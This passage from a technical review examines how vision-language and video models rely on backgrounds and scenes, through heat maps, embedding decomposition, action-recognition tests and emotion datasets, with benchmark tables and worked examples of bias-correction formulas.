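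Naming the strongest cue in the prompt did not reliably narrow the gaps. But in SpuriVerse, a warning clearly raised accuracy, perhaps because that test consists of cases GPT-4o had got wrong, which left more room for improvement. Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on an image encoder's output, without a language model. The classifiers' average recognition gap was about 6 points, similar to the full Qwen2-VL model's gap on the same collection. This is further evidence that the encoder's output already contains the association.

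### Heat maps of influential regions

A *heat map* colours each part of a picture by how much it contributes to a model's answer, so it can reveal reliance on a background that nobody suspected. In one example, *Concept Regions Matter* gives CLIP a picture of a car standing in water. The map highlights the car when CLIP correctly answers "car", but highlights the water and the sky when it answers "ship".

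These maps come from CCI (Cluster-based Concept Importance), the measure that attributed few of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal to the background. For each cluster of similar patches, CCI computes:

importance of a cluster = drop in score when the cluster is hidden / sum of the drops for all clusters

Hiding patches inside the network avoids the black shapes and visible edges that editing the picture leaves. To check that the maps show what matters to CLIP, the researchers took the pixels each map marked as most important and replaced them with noise, a few at a time. If the map is right, CLIP's accuracy should fall quickly. Average accuracy over the whole process was 18.1% with CCI's maps and 24.6% with the next best method's.

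The researchers also built COVAR, a test set that changes one property of a picture at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made eleven more versions of each, changing properties such as size or viewpoint, for a total of 396,000.

The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) by an average of 23.8 points, though some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. By CCI's measure, the background caused 15.6% of the errors on these pictures, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The model got about 48% of the pictures wrong, so errors caused by the background affected only about 7% of all pictures, which is less than a third of the drop in accuracy.

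The editing itself and the loss of helpful context may explain some of the rest. CCI also probably underestimates the background's influence, as the cheetah and jaguar example showed.

Heat maps are less useful for cues that have no specific location. In the experiment with televisions, the lack of colour affected every pixel, so no region would stand out. Even when a map highlights the water, it does not show whether the model used its colour, texture or waves. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that can name the cue. It starts a classifier's weights for a class such as "fire truck" at the position of that phrase in CLIP's shared space. The weights move during training, and the method looks for unrelated concepts they have moved towards.

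### Testing explanations with a planted shortcut

Nobody knows for certain how a large model reaches its answers, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation of them is correct. For *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two models of the same design whose methods they could control. The models answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle.

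The first model's training pictures contained extra red squares in the wrong places, so it had to learn what "left of" means. In the second model's training pictures, every red square was in the right place, so it could count all the red squares and ignore the rest of the question. The second model answered every question correctly on pictures of this kind, but its accuracy fell to 49% on the first model's pictures. It still correctly answered every question there that did not involve position, which confirms that it had learned the planted shortcut.

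A good explanation method should give clearly different results for the two models. None of the five methods tested did so reliably:

- MultiViz placed about 44% of its heat map's weight on the relevant objects for both models.
- MultiSHAP placed more weight on them for the model with the shortcut (69%) than for the other (62%).
- DIME produced maps so diffuse that they often covered the right objects by accident.
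- EMAP and InterSHAP give a single number for how much a model combines picture and text. For the model without the shortcut, this number fell as the questions involved more objects, although it should have risen.

Part of the failure may be inherent in heat maps. Both models have to find the red squares, and they differ mainly in whether they use the squares' position relative to the circle. A map of important regions can easily miss that difference. A photographic background occupies its own part of the picture, so a heat map should have a better chance of exposing a model's reliance on it. CCI was not among the five methods tested. A similar pair of models with a planted background cue would be the natural way to test it.

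### Splitting an embedding into object and background

Researchers call the list of numbers that CLIP's encoder produces for a picture its *embedding*. If the embedding were the sum of one part for the object and another for the background, researchers could remove the background's influence without naming any of the cues in it. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested how close this is to the truth. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures and computed an additivity score:

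S = cosine similarity between v(object and background together) and v(object alone) + v

Here v is the embedding, scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means the embedding of the combined picture points in the same direction as the sum of its parts' embeddings. The average score was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. A comparable network trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72.

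CLIP's score of 0.82 means that the sum leaves about a third of the squared length of the combined embedding unexplained (1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33). The score also needs a baseline, because CLIP places all natural images in a fairly narrow range of directions. If any two unrelated images had a similarity of 0.6, a picture unrelated to either part would still score 0.67. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found a similar additive structure in scenes with several objects.

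*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* includes the leftover part explicitly:

embedding = object part + background part + interaction + remainder

The interaction covers whatever depends on the particular combination, such as a boat being easier to recognise on water. The method estimates the background part from the patches that match none of the candidate answers. It then subtracts a multiple of the background's score from the full score:

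corrected score = score of the whole picture − λ × score of the background part

Suppose a picture of a landbird on a lake scores 0.28 for "waterbird" and 0.26 for "landbird", and the background part alone scores 0.22 and 0.16. With λ = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.18, so the prediction is "landbird". The full method also combines the object part with other backgrounds and averages the results. The backgrounds come from a collection of scenes, other test pictures or written descriptions. The ranges in the table cover all three sources.

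| CLIP image encoder | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% | 65.7–79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 67.1–82.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% | 80.8–85.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% | 63.4–68.4% |

The researchers did not retrain CLIP, so its original embeddings must contain enough separate information about the bird to correct many of the errors. The separation is incomplete, however. The method treats a patch as background if it matches every candidate answer poorly, which makes it less reliable where the shortcut is strongest. If CLIP associates water closely with "waterbird", a patch of water will match that answer and count partly as object. The gain was also smaller on pasted cars with a misleading scene, where accuracy rose from 37.2% to at most 48.0%.

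*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) had earlier removed named concepts such as "bamboo" from the embeddings, which raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%. Removing an estimate of the whole background produced larger gains, which suggests that a short list of words misses much of the background's influence, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

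Zaazou and Thomas went further and retrained the encoder. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. The object part stays the same, while the background parts average out to a constant that carries no information about the object. They then trained the encoder to produce this average, the object's *anchor*, whatever the background. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, using Waterbirds data in which 95% or 100% of the birds had the matching background.

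| CLIP encoder | Worst-group accuracy, 95% matching | Worst-group accuracy, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Trained on the same pasted pictures with class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Trained with anchors | 92.1% | 91.8% |

When every training bird appears against its matching background, the classifier has no reason to rely on the bird rather than the background. The rise from 24.5% to 91.8% therefore shows that the retrained encoder's output contains little usable information about the background but still distinguishes the birds. The middle row shows that much of the gain comes from seeing varied backgrounds, and another 20 points from the anchors.

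The training changed the encoder, so this result does not show that the two parts were equally separate in the original embeddings. In the same study, retraining only the last layer of a classifier with examples from all four groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.3%. A simple classifier can evidently learn to disregard the background if its training data contain enough conflict cases.

Additivity alone does not predict how well a model avoids relying on the background, because an encoder can represent object and background separately and still place the background close to the wrong word. SigLIP 2 had a higher additivity score than CLIP, but their worst-group accuracy was about the same when both matched pictures directly to text, at 50.9% for SigLIP 2 and 51.3% for CLIP. After training with anchors, worst-group accuracy rose to only 59.1% for SigLIP 2, compared with 72.1% for CLIP.

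Waterbirds is also an easy case for this kind of separation. Its images, like those used for the anchors, contain cut-out birds, and both sets draw on the same collections of birds and scenes. Real photographs are harder because an object's surroundings affect the light and shadow on it. Zaazou and Thomas still found gains of more than 10 points in worst-group accuracy on pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal. For cars and trucks in real photographs, the gain was 30 points, although their pasted pictures included no trucks.

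## Naming actions from the scene in video

A single frame of a snowy slope makes "skiing" a good guess, because people filmed on snowy slopes are usually skiing. Recognising the movement itself can take many frames, and models tend to learn the easier cue, which is the scene.

Researchers studied this problem before video-language models existed. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) called it scene bias and examined it in classifiers that pick an action from a fixed list. According to *SlotVTG* (2026), that paper found that such classifiers could reach high accuracy from the scene without using the action itself. *SlotVTG* also mentions Diving48, an earlier data set designed to reduce the problem. Every clip in it shows a dive, so recognising a pool does not help distinguish the classes.

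### People on the wrong background

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) compared classifiers, CLIP-like models and a video-language model on conflict cases. Their main test, HAT Action Swap, pastes a person from a video of one action onto the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. They measured *person accuracy*, the share of swapped videos for which a model names the person's action, and *background error*, the share for which it names the background's action (the background-following rate from earlier).

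Zhou and colleagues also used Mimetics, a collection of real videos in which people mime actions away from their usual settings.

CLIP and SigLIP 2 received only the middle frame of each video and chose among the 400 action names of Kinetics, a large collection of action videos. In an easier version, the options were the person's action, the action associated with the background and three random actions.

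| Model | Options | Person accuracy | Background error | Accuracy on mimed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 5.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 4.6% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
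| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. But with 400 options, CLIP chose neither in about 81% of the videos, so only about a sixth of its errors named the background's action. The background may have caused a larger share of the errors, because the score counts only the exact action the background came from, and Kinetics has several related actions, such as those involving basketball.

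CLIP's errors depended heavily on the background. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos and named the person's action for 4%. It named the background's action for 75% of the videos when the background came from decorating a Christmas tree, but for 0% when it came from dancing ballet, playing the clarinet or washing feet. Zhou and colleagues explain that a clarinettist could be almost anywhere, whereas a weather map nearly always accompanies a forecast. Yet even on the clarinet backgrounds, CLIP, which saw only one frame of each video, named the person's action in only 11% of the videos.

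Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself. If the cut-out contains only the person, a violinist may appear on the new background without the violin, or someone cutting a pineapple may appear without the pineapple. The edit then removes part of the evidence for the correct action, while the new background strongly suggests a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these synthetic videos may not follow real-world trends, and they report no control with people pasted onto another background of the same action.

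*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) renders the same computer-generated actions in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium, which avoids cutting and pasting. Models recognised jogging and cartwheels about equally well in all three places, but their accuracy for golf and celebrating varied considerably. The park led models to answer "golf" whatever the figure was doing. The background may matter less for jogging and cartwheels because those movements are large and distinctive.

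### More parameters and more frames

InternVL3-78B has almost ten times as many parameters as InternVL3-8B. Its person accuracy was 5.4 points higher, but it named the background's action about as often, with a background error only 0.4 points lower. The improvement came almost entirely from the three random options, which the smaller model chose in 10.9% of the videos and the larger model in 5.9%.

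With more frames, person accuracy rose and background error fell. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that information over time directs the model towards the movement. The improvement could also occur because a larger sample of frames is more likely to include a pose that reveals the action. Showing the model the same frames in random order would help separate these explanations, since shuffling preserves the poses but disrupts the movement.

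Zhou and colleagues conclude that video-language models rely less on the background than CLIP and SigLIP 2 do, but those two received one frame, while the video-language model InternVL3 received several. Part of InternVL3's advantage may therefore come from the extra frames rather than from its language model.

### Telling the model to ignore the background

Zhou and colleagues tested prompts on GPT-4o mini, again with five options. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, and GPT-4.1 wrote 20 more, revising its wording after each round of results.

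| Prompt | Person accuracy | Background error |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 39.1% | 51.4% |
| Use only the person | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Use only the background | 35.8% | 53.0% |
| Best prompt by GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 41.6% |

Telling the model to use only the background raised its background error by less than two points, so it behaved much the same without that instruction.

The best prompt, which began "Ignore where the video takes place", lowered the background error by 9.9 points. Its wording may matter more than its meaning. Nearly all of the 20 automatic prompts gave the same instruction in different words, but their person accuracy was either around 40% or around 46%. All eight prompts that opened with "ignore" or "disregard" scored around 46%.

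Background error and person accuracy can also fall together. Adding "a video of a human" to each answer option lowered the background error to 46.7%, but it also lowered person accuracy to 33.9%, because the model chose the random options more often. A lower background error is good evidence of better action recognition only if person accuracy rises with it.

### Cutting out the person

If the background misleads a model, removing it should help. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only from scratch on 24,668 Kinetics videos of 50 actions, using either the full frames or frames with everything but the person blacked out. They also tried a network that learns how much weight to give the person and the background, and added training videos of people pasted onto unrelated scenes.

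| Training | Ordinary videos | Person accuracy | Background error | Mimed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Learned weighting | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Whole picture, with pasted people added | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |

Without the background, the network almost never named the action associated with it, but accuracy on ordinary videos fell by more than half. Some of the lost accuracy must have come from valid inferences from the background. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a swimmer, whose movements are hard to identify without the water. Blacking out the surroundings can also remove objects that are part of the action.

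Accuracy on mimed actions stayed below 10%, so removing the shortcut was not enough to make the network recognise movement well. The learned weighting kept the useful context but also most of the background errors.

Like the random backgrounds in the earlier ImageNet-9 experiment, adding pasted people improved results on conflict cases and worsened them on ordinary videos. The added videos look like the swapped test videos, which may explain part of the gain. But accuracy also rose on videos of mimed actions, which contain no pasting. This supports the view that the usual pairing of actions and scenes in the training data causes some of the reliance on the scene.

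### Scenes with nobody in them

If a model reports skiing in a video of an empty mountain, movement can't have misled it. For *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 601 YouTube videos of scenes without people and 719 of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library. They gave GPT-4 only the name of each scene and asked which actions would be likely there. The tested models then answered yes/no questions about these likely but absent actions, paired with questions whose correct answer was "yes". A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

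| Model | Empty scene: action | Unusual place: action | Unusual place: scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| VideoChat2 | 30.8% | 42.0% | 51.0% |
| ST-LLM | 24.8% | 44.4% | 36.3% |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9% | 38.4% | 80.3% |

A score below 25% doesn't necessarily mean that the scene caused the model's errors, since answering "yes" to every question gives a score of zero. The scene questions test for the reverse error, in which a model reports a boxing ring that isn't there because the video shows boxing.

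Bae and colleagues' own model, MASH-VLM, keeps information about the layout of the frames separate from information about change over time inside the language model. When they blocked direct exchange between the two, the average score rose from 42.1% to 45.4%, and a change in how the model encodes position raised it to 57.9%. They regard mixing the two kinds of information as a cause of the errors. However, MASH-VLM did worse than VideoChat2 and ST-LLM at naming actions in unusual places. It improved at rejecting actions in empty scenes and at naming scenes, neither of which requires recognising a movement when the scene suggests a different one.

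A test inside a model had a similar result on a much smaller scale. In one example from *VADER* (2026), the researchers erased the parts of the model's visual input that most influenced its answer, mainly those showing a person handling an object. When they did, the probability the model gave to a wrong action that suited the scene rose from 56% to 70%.

### Actions that usually happen in such a place

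A person in a kitchen might be cooking, washing up or opening the refrigerator. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report actions like these more often when the actions are more typical of the scene. The whole benchmark has 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions, which also cover objects, neighbouring actions, expected outcomes and similar-looking movements.

For the scene questions, Chen and colleagues counted actions in 15 kinds of scene in Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities. For each kind of scene, they computed each action's share of the total and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the scene. They then asked about actions that were common in the scene and had a positive PMI with it but were absent from the clip.

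Each action has a plain question ("Does the video show…?") and a negated one ("Does the video show no one…?"). For an absent action, the right answers are "no" and "yes", respectively:

accuracy on absent actions = ½ × (share of "no" to the plain question + share of "yes" to the negated question)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows the results for scenes and actions. The last two columns come from a separate analysis, so their averages differ slightly from the combined figures.

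| Model | Present actions | Absent actions | Absent, plain question | Absent, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-LM-8B | 86.1% | 73.3% | 83.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.6% | 61.3% | 67.2% | 52.7% |
| Molmo-2-8B | 91.2% | 57.0% | 84.4% | 31.1% |
| Tarsier2-7B | 90.9% | 56.0% | 82.9% | 28.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.7% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 92.0% | 52.0% | 49.8% | 53.0% |
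| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 77.9% | 49.8% | 28.9% | 70.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 89.1% | 46.5% | 72.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3% | 43.1% | 85.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.6% | 39.2% | 11.6% | 66.0% |

All ten models did better on present actions than on absent ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that recognising actions and resisting false ones are largely separate abilities. But the combined scores also partly measure how models handle negation. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to practically every negated question, whether or not the action was there, so we can learn little from its 43.1% score about the effect of scenes. When the question wasn't negated, four models correctly rejected more than 80% of absent actions.

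Chen and colleagues also used Qwen3-VL to sort the absent actions by how typical they were of the scene. Among the most typical actions, they then compared those that were more specific to the scene with those that were less specific, as measured by PMI.

| Absent action | Plain question | Negated question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6% of the scene's actions | 89.4% | 43.0% | 66.2% |
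| 1.6–3.1% | 68.9% | 43.7% | 56.3% |
| 3.1–4.7% | 62.6% | 32.6% | 47.6% |
| 4.7–6.3% | 47.6% | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Typical, most specific to the scene | 89.3% | 43.8% | 66.6% |
| Typical, moderately specific | 75.8% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| Typical, least specific | 56.7% | 26.7% | 41.7% |

Average accuracy fell from 66.2% to 48.6% as actions became more typical, with a slight rise at the last step that came entirely from the negated questions. On plain questions, accuracy fell at every step, from 89.4% to 47.6%, which is a much clearer sign that the model reports what usually happens in such a place.

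The results for specificity are more surprising. If the association between scene and action were the only cause, the model should most often invent the actions that the scene makes especially likely. It instead invented the least specific ones most often. The definition of PMI helps to explain this:

log(share in the scene) = log(share in the whole collection) + PMI

Among actions with the same share in a scene, those with a lower PMI must therefore be more common overall. Cooking makes up 3.9% of the actions in kitchens and about 0.6% of those in the whole collection, a ratio of 6.3 (PMI 1.84). Opening a door makes up 4.2% of the actions in entryways and about 1.6% overall, a ratio of only 2.7. The model seems to report some actions by default in many settings, such as opening, taking or holding something. Typicality within a scene reflects both these defaults and the effect of the scene,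 so scene association alone cannot explain the decline in the upper half of the table.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs stronger visual evidence for a specific action such as cooking than for picking something up. Missing labels could produce the same pattern, because an annotator may not record someone briefly opening a door or picking up a cup, and the model's "yes" would then be correct. Annotators are most likely to miss common, inconspicuous actions. The analysis also covers only one model and compares different clips rather than edited pairs.

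More frames had a mixed effect in a related test of Qwen3-VL on actions involving a given object. Going from 2 to 128 frames raised accuracy on present actions from 31.9% to 76.4% but lowered it on absent ones from 73.8% to 43.9%. With few frames, the model mostly answered that the action had not happened. When it had to choose among four options, more frames raised the share of correct answers from 27.9% to 50.8%, while the share of answers naming the action most expected with that object stayed near 30%. These results are less encouraging than InternVL3's improvement with more frames, although the absent actions here were suggested by objects rather than backgrounds.

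Expectations can also come from the movement itself. Chen and colleagues cut sports videos before the outcome and asked models whether the clips showed it. When a dive was cut 10% of the way through, Qwen3-VL correctly answered 80.4% of the time that the clip didn't show the diver entering the water. Its accuracy fell to 13.5% when the cut came at 40% and to 0.5% when it came at 70%. The diver did reach the water after the cut, so the model's inference about the dive was sound even though its answer about the clip was wrong.

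### Keeping the scene and changing the action

The opposite test keeps the scene the same and changes the action. For *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) took one frame from a real video and had a language model propose several actions that could follow. An image editor drew the end of each action, and a video generator produced a clip of about three seconds leading up to that ending. All the clips from one frame share a setting, so a model that used only the setting could not tell them apart.

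Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right action from a list in 68.6% of cases and InternVL3-9B in 65.3%. The researchers then trained the models on 26,167 preference pairs. *Text preferences* reward a model for ranking the right description of a clip above a description of another action in the same scene. *Video preferences* keep the description fixed and reward the model for assigning it a higher probability with the right clip than with the wrong one.

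| Accuracy | Before | Text preferences | Text and video preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choosing the action | 68.6% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| InternVL3-9B, choosing the action | 65.3% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordering several actions | 16.5% | 37.1% | 43.8% |
| InternVL3-9B, ordering several actions | 13.2% | 56.4% | 61.3% |

Most of the gain in naming actions came from text preferences alone, while comparing clips helped more with the order of actions. The models may not have learned to follow movement, because the final frame of each clip shows the completed action and may be enough to identify it. Ten reviewers per example judged 87.8% of a sample of labels correct. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that traces left by the generator could serve as shortcuts, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because InternVL3 also improved from 64.6% to 73.7% on EventHallusion,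 a separate test.

For *No Place to Hide* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos with closely matched backgrounds and different foregrounds. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.3%, GPT-5-mini 64.8% and people 89.2%. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false answers. Errors on these pairs do not show that a model relied on the background, because neither video needs to contain a misleading scene.

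### What high scores can hide

Ordinary video benchmarks seldom include such controls. *Lost in Time* (2024) found that models could solve supposedly temporal tasks in MVBench, a widely used benchmark, from a random frame or a shuffled video. One of these tasks was fine-grained action recognition.

Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Oasis*, applied six shortcut tests to 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks. They found that models could answer 54% of the questions (55% in a revised version) without visual input or without temporal context. A model that answered all of those correctly and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 66% without having to follow events over time.

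The 55% does not measure background bias, because it includes questions that models can answer from general knowledge and others for which one frame is good evidence, such as whether the weather is sunny. For an action question, a correct answer from one frame could come from the scene, an object or a telling pose, and the overall score does not distinguish them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends text-only, single-frame and shuffled-order tests for this reason, along with pairs of nearly identical videos that have different answers.

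Lim and colleagues also checked whether the flagged questions depended less on the video. They gave Eagle2.5, an open video-language model, only the relevant part of each video. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on questions the filter had kept, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on the flagged ones.

On the 11,332 questions that survived filtering, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7%, Qwen3-VL-8B 33.8% and GPT-4o 27.5%, compared with 25.6% for guessing. Lim and colleagues take these scores as evidence of a large gap in the models' ability to reason about space and time. The filter exaggerates that gap because it discards questions that models find easy and keeps any with a wrong answer key. It also discards action questions when the scene suggests the right answer and keeps them when it suggests a wrong one. Some of the low scores may therefore come from models inferring the action from the scene.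 Counting the wrong answers that name the action most typical of the setting would show how often this happens.

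## Reading a person's emotion from the setting

Emotions are harder to check than actions, partly because people themselves use the setting to interpret a face. To check whether a man on a baseball field is playing the violin, anyone can watch his arms.

Aviezer, Hassin and colleagues (2008) found in *Angry, Disgusted, or Afraid?* that viewers saw very different emotions in identical faces placed in different contexts. According to the review *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the researchers put disgusted faces on actors' bodies, and viewers called the face angry on 80% of trials when the rest of the picture suggested anger. It also describes a second experiment, in which viewers judged 80% of the disgusted faces to be negative when the man was holding soiled underwear, but none when he was a bodybuilder showing off his muscles.

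*Asymmetries of Influence* notes that these experiments used only disgusted faces and that some of the pictures included props. The effect was largest for anger and smallest for fear, and it depended on how closely each expression resembles disgust. Posture, like the face, is core evidence for an emotion, so much of this research concerns conflicts between face and posture rather than between a person and a background.

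*Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (Steward, Mewton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Righart and de Gelder in which viewers recognised a disgusted face more often against a background of rubbish than against one of flowers. Their wrong answers often matched the scene, even though they had been told to ignore it.

People give context more weight when the face is less informative, as they should under Bayes' rule. Steward and colleagues also describe a study in which viewers could not tell from a tennis player's face alone whether the player had just won or lost a point. When the researchers added a winning or losing body, viewers rated the same face as positive or negative to match. *Faces in Context* reports that posture had the most influence on faces midway between happy and fearful. But people cannot reliably ignore the setting when asked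 to, which matters when their judgements are used as the correct answers for a model.

### Labels from people who saw the scene

Two collections dominate research on recognising emotions in context. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, EMOTIC, which has 23,571 photographs with 34,320 labelled people. Annotators could give each person any of 26 labels, such as happiness, sadness and anticipation. Some photographs come from existing collections. The researchers found the rest through web searches that combined places and activities with words for emotions, and these searches may have tied certain emotions to certain places.

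Annotators saw the whole photograph with a box around one person and were instructed to select each emotion that applied "to the person in the given context". Kosti and colleagues explain why they wanted annotators to consider the context, using a picture of a boy whose face, seen alone, looks surprised. The full picture shows him blowing out birthday candles, and they conclude that he probably feels happy, excited and engaged.

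An annotator who infers from a cake that someone is happy may well be right, but the label then already contains that inference. Suppose a guest at a party looks slightly unhappy, and an annotator who sees the balloons labels her "happy". A model that answers "sad" because of her face is then marked wrong, while a model that uses only the balloons is marked right. Such labels make the setting look more informative than it is and hide some of the errors it causes.

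Kosti and colleagues trained one network on the person alone and another on the person and the full picture. Adding the full picture raised the best mean average precision (mAP) from 23.9% to 27.4%. This score measures how well a model ranks people who have a label above those who do not, averaged over the 26 labels. Part of the gain must be genuine, because more than a quarter of the people have a partly hidden or very blurred face. Another part may come from predicting how the setting influenced the annotators, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

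The labels are also noisy. Agreement between annotators was about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each training photograph had only one annotator, so the training data includes individual guesses about what people feel at parties. Steward and colleagues use "agreement" rather than "accuracy" for judgements of this kind because the reference labels come from other observers, not from the person in the picture.

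The second collection, CAER-S, has about 70,000 still images from 79 television shows, and each image has one of seven emotion labels. Television makers choose sets and lighting to suit the mood, so emotion and setting may be more closely linked in these images than in everyday life. The images were also split at random into training and test sets. If frames from one scene ended up in both, a model could label a test image correctly by matching its background to a training image.

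### Scenes that contain only one label

In their study of context bias, Yang and colleagues measured how closely emotions and places go together in these collections. They used a network trained on photographs of places to assign each image to a scene category, and took the 200 most frequent categories for each of three emotions. For each category they computed the *conditional entropy* of the label, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the scene is known. If a share q of the images in a scene have the label "happy", the entropy in bits is:

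H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

The entropy of an emotion label in a scene category is 1 when half the category's images have the label and 0 when all or none of them do. In EMOTIC, about 40% of the scene categories had zero entropy for anger and about 45% for happiness. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation of a severe context bias.

Small categories can produce such zeros by chance. A category with a single image always has zero entropy. If an emotion is equally common everywhere and a category has n images, the probability that they all agree is qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ:

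| Images in the scene category | Emotion in 10% of all images | Emotion in 50% of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 12% | less than 0.1% |

A rare emotion such as anger could therefore have a large share of zeros without any tie between emotion and place, if many scene categories have ten images or fewer. The scene network distinguishes 365 categories, so an even spread of EMOTIC's photographs would give each about 65. But photographs of people are not spread evenly over places, and many categories may contain only a handful. To check, one could shuffle the emotion labels among the images and recount the zeros. Only the excess over the shuffled count would be evidence of bias.

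The count can also miss bias. A scene in which 99 of 100 people are happy has an entropy of 0.08, so it is left out of the count, although a model would learn almost the same shortcut from it as from a scene with zero entropy. Other evidence also supports the link between setting and emotion. Kosti and colleagues found that the mix of emotions differed considerably between places. Excitement was common on ski slopes, and sadness and annoyance were more frequent at work than in sport.

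### Averaging over scenes

Yang and colleagues tried to remove this bias with a method called CCIM. It builds on the *backdoor adjustment*, a formula for estimating a causal effect when a confounder is known. An ordinary model's prediction can be written as an average over possible scenes, weighted by how well each scene fits the picture:

ordinary: P(happy | picture) = sum over scenes of P(happy | picture, scene) × P(scene | picture)

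The adjustment replaces the last factor with how common each scene is in the whole collection:

adjusted: P(happy | do(picture)) = sum over scenes of P(happy | picture, scene) × P(scene)

The invented collection from the discussion of PMI illustrates the effect. Parties make up 20% of its photographs, and 90% of the people at parties are happy, compared with 40% elsewhere. The table is based on a model that correctly combines these rates with the expression on a guest's face. In this example, a glum look is three times as common among sad people as among happy ones, and a tearful face is fifty times as common.

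| Guest at a party | P(happy), if party | P(happy), if elsewhere | Ordinary prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face turned away | 90% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Slightly glum | 75% | 18% | 75% | 30% |
| Tearful | 15% | 1% | 15% | 4% |

For the glum guest, the adjusted probability of "happy" is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 18% ≈ 30%, so the answer changes from "happy" to "sad". The adjustment removes the advantage that "happy" gets from the party setting. This corrects an error if the guest is sad, but three out of four party guests with this expression are happy, and the adjusted answer is wrong for all of them. When the face is turned away, the setting is the only evidence available, and the adjustment discards it.

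The adjustment also doesn't guarantee the right answer for a sad guest. If 80% of people outside parties were happy too, the adjusted probability of "happy" for that guest would be 61%, and the answer would still be "happy". EMOTIC contains more positive labels than negative ones.

A deeper problem is that the formula changes the weights of the scenes but not the picture, which still contains the balloons. If a network has learned to answer "happy" whenever it detects balloons, P(happy | picture, scene) may be 95% for "party" and 90% for "elsewhere", giving a weighted average of 91%. And if the training data contain no sad people at parties, as the zeros for some scenes suggest, the network cannot learn from the data what to estimate for such a person.

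CCIM only approximates the formula. It blacks out the labelled person in every training image, sorts what remains into 128 or 256 types of scene, and adds a term to the model's internal features:

added term = sum over scene types of (relevance to this picture × average features of the type × share of training images)

The last factor adjusts for how common each scene is. When Yang and colleagues left it out, mAP on EMOTIC fell by only 0.25 points for one model and 0.08 for another. When they replaced the scene features with random numbers, the whole gain disappeared. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the model information about scenes, not from weighting them by frequency.

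### Subtracting what the scene predicts

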